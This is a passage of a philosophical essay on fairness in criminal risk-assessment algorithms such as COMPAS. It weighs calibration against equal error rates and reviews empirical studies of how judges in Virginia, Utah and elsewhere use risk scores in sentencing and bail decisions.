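Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defends calibration with an example in which nobody could suspect prejudice. Each person gets a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and Hedden divides the people at random between two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as a risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Room A has twelve coins labelled 0.75 and eight labelled 0.125. Room B has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. If the coins land in proportion to their labels, each room has ten heads, so the base rates are equal.

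The false positive rate is nevertheless 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B. Predictions of heads are correct 75% of the time in A and 60% in B. Room B has worse error rates because its coins are harder to predict. The algorithm doesn't use information about which room a coin is in, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict better. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair, and that any criterion it violates cannot be necessary for fairness. Of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, it satisfies only calibration.

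Hedden's positive reason for requiring calibration is that without it, the same score is different evidence about different people. Long explains why this would matter to a judge. Suppose a judge thinks that detaining someone needlessly is four times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. If only these mistakes count, the judge should detain people whose risk is above 80%. Suppose also that a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants but a 60% risk for black ones, and the judge, not knowing this, detains everyone with an 8. The judge is then treating needless detention as four times as bad for white defendants but only one and a half times as bad for black ones, which calibration would prevent.

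Equalising error rates, by contrast, can require a judge to treat people with the same risk differently. Long adds that this does not necessarily help the disadvantaged group. If the state gave cash to people with high scores instead of detaining them, equalising the false positive rates would make it harder for black defendants to get the money.

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) disputes the idea that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone. She imagines an algorithm that is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. A score of 8 means an 80% chance of the outcome for white people, black people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, but 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a white woman of 20, has a score of 8. Her risk is 80% if the judge thinks of her as white, 67.5% as a woman, and 70% as a white woman of 20. Calibration by race does not determine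 which figure is right for Emily, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group.

This is a good objection to the claim that a calibrated score gives an individual's true risk. It is weaker against Hedden's narrower concern, unfairness to people because they belong to a particular group. Calibration by race still rules out Long's example, in which judges unknowingly apply a lower threshold to black defendants.

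Other critics doubt that the coins are a good guide to real cases. A reply to Hedden summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the other criteria are not necessary for every automated system, but argues that they may be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike room membership, influences the features used for prediction, but he thinks one fair algorithm that violates a criterion shows that fairness does not always require it. He is right about that, but fairness might still require equal error rates where the differences between groups come from past injustice.

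Hedden could accept part of what Lippert-Rasmussen says about Job Market, because a positive prediction is also more reliable for one group than for the other in the coin case, and Hedden sees nothing unfair in that. They disagree if the committee's verdict is the only evidence about each applicant, because calibrated estimates would then have to take sex into account. Hedden considers a similar case with unlabelled coins, where people know only that coins land heads 10% of the time in one room and 30% in the other. He is inclined to give up blindness to group membership if it and calibration cannot both be necessary for fairness. In Job Market, this would mean taking the same verdict to give a man an 84% chance of being qualified and a woman a 27% chance. Lippert-Rasmussen's view is more attractive here, since a committee that hired on those estimates would be favouring men because they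 are men.

It is less clear that this helps the case for changing COMPAS. The committee gets equal error rates by ignoring sex, whereas judges could equalise COMPAS's error rates only by treating the same score differently for black and white offenders. Someone who thinks the committee is fair because it ignores sex could oppose that adjustment because it takes race into account. Job Market shows that calibration is not always necessary for fairness, but it does not show that fairness is ever a reason to give up calibration when a race-blind score already provides it.

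Lippert-Rasmussen thinks fairness may "in principle" count in favour of adjusting scores to equalise error rates, but he does not say that American judges should do so. Preventing crime and keeping the courts politically legitimate also matter, and he does not try to weigh them. In the 2024 article he writes that perhaps neither error-rate parity nor calibration defines algorithmic fairness.

### What the recorded base rates measure

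The argument so far has treated the difference in base rates as a difference in how often people reoffend, but the Broward data record only arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the people ProPublica counted as not reoffending must therefore have committed crimes without being caught. If the police catch black offenders more often than white ones, the recorded rates will differ more than the real ones.

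Suppose 60% of both black and white offenders reoffend, but the police arrest 85% of the black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. The recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, the same as in Broward County, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. If those arrest rates held at every score, a score that meant a 50% chance of arrest in both groups would mean a 59% chance of a new crime for a black offender and a 77% chance for a white one. The score would be calibrated for arrests but would understate the risk that white offenders will reoffend, relative to black offenders.

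In that situation, supporters of calibration would have to object to COMPAS too. Long accepts that if judges read the scores as the risk of reoffending and biased policing has distorted the arrest figures, the scores are miscalibrated and need correcting. But he would correct them only for that distortion, which might take a larger or smaller change than error-rate parity requires. Lippert-Rasmussen adds that such an adjustment would counteract the prejudices of people such as police officers, not a bias that arises in the machine.

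Neither Chouldechova nor Long estimates how much of the recorded gap comes from policing. Without such an estimate, nobody can tell whether COMPAS is calibrated for crime. Northpointe's defence shows only that it was roughly calibrated for arrests.

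## Would a human judge be fairer?

A court that gives up risk scores still has to judge how dangerous an offender is, so the scores could be unfair and still be fairer than the alternative. In Fossum's account of a 2020 interview with Lippert-Rasmussen, American judges used to give black offenders tougher sentences out of unconscious bias, and courts adopted algorithms because they seemed more neutral. Fossum also describes algorithms as cheaper and more precise than the psychological interviews and tests that came before them.

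Lippert-Rasmussen's complaint that the scores stigmatise black Americans is moral, and it could hold even if the favourable claims were all true. Those claims are factual, and the wording is Fossum's, not Lippert-Rasmussen's.

Virginia, at least, adopted risk scores to free up prison beds, not to correct biased judges. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the state had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders, so it needed to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. Lippert-Rasmussen is more cautious about precision in his later Lund chapter, where he leaves open whether COMPAS is more accurate than the usual ways of assessing risk. Experiments have not settled the question. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review studies in which people sometimes predicted reoffending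 as well as an algorithm and sometimes did worse. But most of the participants were laypeople reading short, tidy case descriptions, whereas a judge has a full file.

### One standard for people and machines

The Lund chapter also argues that the same standard of fairness applies to people and machines. Otherwise, we could draw no conclusions about COMPAS from the hiring committee in Job Market. Lippert-Rasmussen considers four differences between the two cases and rejects them all.

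The most obvious difference between the committee and the computer is that only the computer uses an algorithm. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that in a broad sense an algorithm is any procedure that extracts patterns from data, so the committee uses one too. In a narrow sense it is a precise mathematical formula, which the committee lacks. But he imagines two openings with the same applicants, one filled by the committee and the other by a computer. If they reach the same verdict on every applicant, he finds it incredible that anyone could complain of unfair bias in only one case.

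This seems right about bias in the verdicts, but it does not show that the two procedures are equally good. The stigma he described in 2020 came from the use of algorithms, so two courts could pass identical sentences and only the one that used an algorithm would stigmatise anyone. He can say that stigma is a different wrong from unfair bias, but then a machine could be no more biased than a judge and still be worse because of the stigma.

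Another suggestion is that prison harms people while a job benefits them. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that one could equally describe avoiding a long sentence as a benefit. He adds that if the job turned out to be bad, we would not change our minds about what makes the hiring fair.

This is his weakest reply, because an applicant can turn down a bad job. Suppose instead that the committee selects people for compulsory military service, with the same numbers as in Job Market, so that 84% of the men it selects are fit to serve but only 27% of the women. An unfit woman is no more likely to be selected than an unfit man, but the state would be forcing women into the army on the basis of a verdict that is usually wrong for women and usually right for men. A state that harms people owes them good evidence that the harm is justified, and an employer owes applicants nothing comparable. Miscalibration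 gives these women a complaint that the rejected men in Job Market do not have, even if, as Lippert-Rasmussen could say, the complaint is about weak evidence and not about bias.

He responds better to the suggestion that employers judge people on individual evidence they freely offer, while COMPAS relies on statistics and court records. He imagines an employer who assesses applicants using statistics about their groups, and offenders who volunteer for a version of COMPAS that uses only individual information. He conjectures that neither change would alter anyone's view of calibration. The contrast is not very sharp anyway, since a committee reading a CV also relies on what it knows about other people with similar CVs.

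The last difference is that courts belong to the state, which may have helped cause the unequal reoffending rates and so cannot deny responsibility for them as a private employer might. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a case in which all black offenders in the United States are recent immigrants whose criminal dispositions result from injustice in their countries of origin. He guesses that people who care about calibration would still care about it in that case. He also thinks that whether the employer is the state makes no difference to fair hiring.

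These replies work against someone who wants calibration in court but not in hiring. They are weaker against the opposite view, that a state which helped cause the difference in reoffending owes black offenders more than calibration. If the American state is partly to blame, it has a reason to spare them some of the burden of the court's mistakes. That reason is absent in the immigrant example, because there the state is not to blame.

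Lippert-Rasmussen calls his case inconclusive, since someone might think of a fifth difference between hiring and sentencing. He relies on the burden of proof, which he puts on those who think the two differ. That is reasonable for the difference that a computer is involved, but less so for the others, because the law already demands far more of a criminal court than of an employer. He also tests the differences one at a time, while a real court harms people, acts for the state and uses evidence those people did not offer, all at once.

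### Compared with what?

Even if people and machines are held to the same standard, it has to be decided what to measure them against, and contributors to *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence* disagree about this. The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao compares algorithms with existing judges, not with an ideal that no court has ever reached. In *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, Van Wingerden and Plesničar (2022) agree that incremental improvements are worthwhile, but argue that recognising one requires knowing what the ideal is. They therefore ask whether human or machine judges are better able to make a legitimate sentencing decision.

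Chiao's approach works better for discrimination than this objection suggests. We don't need to know the right sentence to see that a judge gives black offenders longer sentences than white offenders with the same record. But a court could close that gap by lengthening the white offenders' sentences, and whether this would be an improvement depends on what they deserved.

Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, his own chapter for the book, is much more willing to say what goal a machine should be given. He discusses a more radical system than COMPAS, one whose output would ordinarily be the sentence. He argues that a properly designed system would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do, because people are bad at weighing many factors at once and fall back on mental shortcuts, whereas a computer can apply a complicated rule the same way every time.

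Thomsen wants people to program the computer from a theory of just sentencing instead of having it learn from past sentences. Machine learning needs correctly decided examples, and he thinks courts have punished people too harshly for their records to supply any. Ososami, reviewing the book, doubts that AI would reduce bias because the tools may repeat prejudiced decisions in their data. Thomsen's approach avoids this problem. If the theory gives weight to something that is more common in one ethnic group, the sentences will still differ between groups, but so would those of a human judge who followed the same theory.

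Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and Thomsen proposes to average them. Suppose we give three theories a 45%, 30% and 25% chance of being true, and they recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison. The weighted average is about 101 days:

0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 = 101.25

He warns that the real calculation would be harder because, on many theories, a sentence that is too long is a worse mistake than one that is too short.

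A good deal of human judgement would remain. Prosecutors would still choose the charges, and judges would still decide whether there were mitigating circumstances. Thomsen acknowledges this, but it weakens his claim that the system would eliminate individual biases. A judge who is slower to see mitigating circumstances in a black offender's case would feed that bias into the computer.

Thomsen worries most about penal populism, meaning politicians' appeals to uninformed demands for harsher punishment. He thinks judges in some countries soften the effects of harsh laws. An automated system designed under the same political pressure would have the harshness built in and no judge to soften it. He concludes that automated sentencing is desirable in theory but that "it may well be the case that we ought not to try".

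Ryberg, one of the book's editors, doubts that we could tell whether such a system had succeeded. In *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence*, Ryberg (2025) argues that we largely lack the ethical theory needed to compare how well a judge and an algorithm set the severity of sentences. Agreement with judges is a poor test, since if bias has led a judge to give eight months where six would be right, an algorithm that gives six is better. But theories of punishment rarely determine whether a particular burglar should get six months or eight.

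Ryberg has a similar doubt about risk scores. The more accurate of two methods is not always the better one, because it may make more of the worse kind of mistake. How bad a false positive is depends partly on whether the extra prison time makes the sentence longer than the crime deserves. His doubts still apply if the algorithm only advises the judge, because someone has to decide whether sentences given with its advice are better than those given without it. Despite these doubts, researchers can measure whether the scores widen or narrow racial gaps.

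### What judges do with the scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three questions: how well a score predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens when a judge receives it. A favorable answer to one does not guarantee a favorable answer to the next.

The most optimistic evidence comes from comparing algorithms with judges. In a 2018 study of bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, following an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. But the simulations replaced the judge with the algorithm, while courts that use risk scores almost always leave the decision to a person.

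From July 2002, Virginia courts scored people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who were otherwise heading for jail or prison. If the score was low enough, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off, who were nearly alike except that only some had this recommendation. Those who had it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. This supports Lippert-Rasmussen's assumption that higher scores generally mean more time in jail or prison, though courts gave alternative punishments to fewer than half of those the tool recommended for them.

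To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the change. Sentences fell for people with low scores and rose for people with high ones, so total incarceration stayed about the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason may be that the score was not very informative. Their *Online Appendix* (2023) reports that it ranked reoffenders above non-reoffenders only 58% of the time, and that a machine-learning model with much more data reached 59%.

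Black defendants had substantially higher scores than others, but Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened the racial gap in sentences across the state, since judges were already sentencing black defendants more harshly. However, the estimate is imprecise. Over six years of data, black defendants' sentences rose by about 6% relative to those of other defendants, with a margin of error from a 2% fall to a 15% rise. The gap did widen in the courts that responded most to the scores.

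Part of the reason was the way judges used their discretion. Among defendants with the same risk score, black defendants received sentences about 27% longer. The difference was still about 13% after Stevenson and Doleac controlled for the sentence recommended by the guidelines, the individual judge, and a second risk score that took race into account. That last control makes it hard to argue that judges were just correcting a score that understated the risk of black defendants. If judges responded to a score in this way, the sentences would be unfair even if the score were perfectly calibrated and had equal error rates.

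Judges often used the same discretion to show leniency to defendants under 23, who had high scores because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending. The scores lengthened these defendants' sentences by about 12% relative to those of older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been about 53%. Judges have long been lenient with young people because they consider them less culpable, so their departures from the recommendations were probably not failures of prediction.

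Taking the decision away from Virginia's judges would therefore have hurt young offenders without clearly helping black ones. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, full compliance with the algorithm lengthened black defendants' sentences by up to 18% or shortened them by up to 7%, relative to other defendants', depending on the sentences assumed. In the published version of the study (2024), they also report that full compliance would have reduced incarceration, which counts in the algorithm's favour.

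Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders is relevant to Thomsen's fear of penal populism. It could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet sentences for rape fell after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges were more lenient with low-scoring offenders because the score protected them from political blame if the offender committed another crime. If sentences had been set automatically, judges could not have shown this leniency.

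Other researchers have since gathered firmer evidence from randomised trials, though about bail rather than sentencing. They tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. In the first trial, in Wisconsin, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, false positive and false negative rates were nevertheless no different whether or not judges had the score, and this held across race and gender.

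A larger trial in Utah suggests that the scores can change decisions. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe 9,855 people for whom chance determined whether the judge saw the assessment. They report that judges released about 18% of defendants without cash bail when they had no score and about 24% when they had one. Even with the score, judges were much harsher than the tool, setting cash bail against its recommendation in 46% of all cases. These figures combine defendants of all races, so they do not show whether black and white defendants benefited equally from the extra leniency.

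In Wisconsin, the tool was harsher than judges, recommending unnecessary cash bail more often than they imposed it. One possible reason is that the assessment scores defendants the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction decides what to recommend for a given score. Two courts could therefore use equally accurate scores and treat the same defendant quite differently.

The effects of risk scores may also fade. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) found that pretrial detention fell by 8.5% when a large Texas county introduced the scores, but that the effect lasted no more than two months. Virginia's judges also seemed to use risk scores less over time, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Pennsylvania's judges overwhelmingly ignore their state's sentencing tool.

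Judges are sometimes right to ignore the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 bail judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. Those judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.
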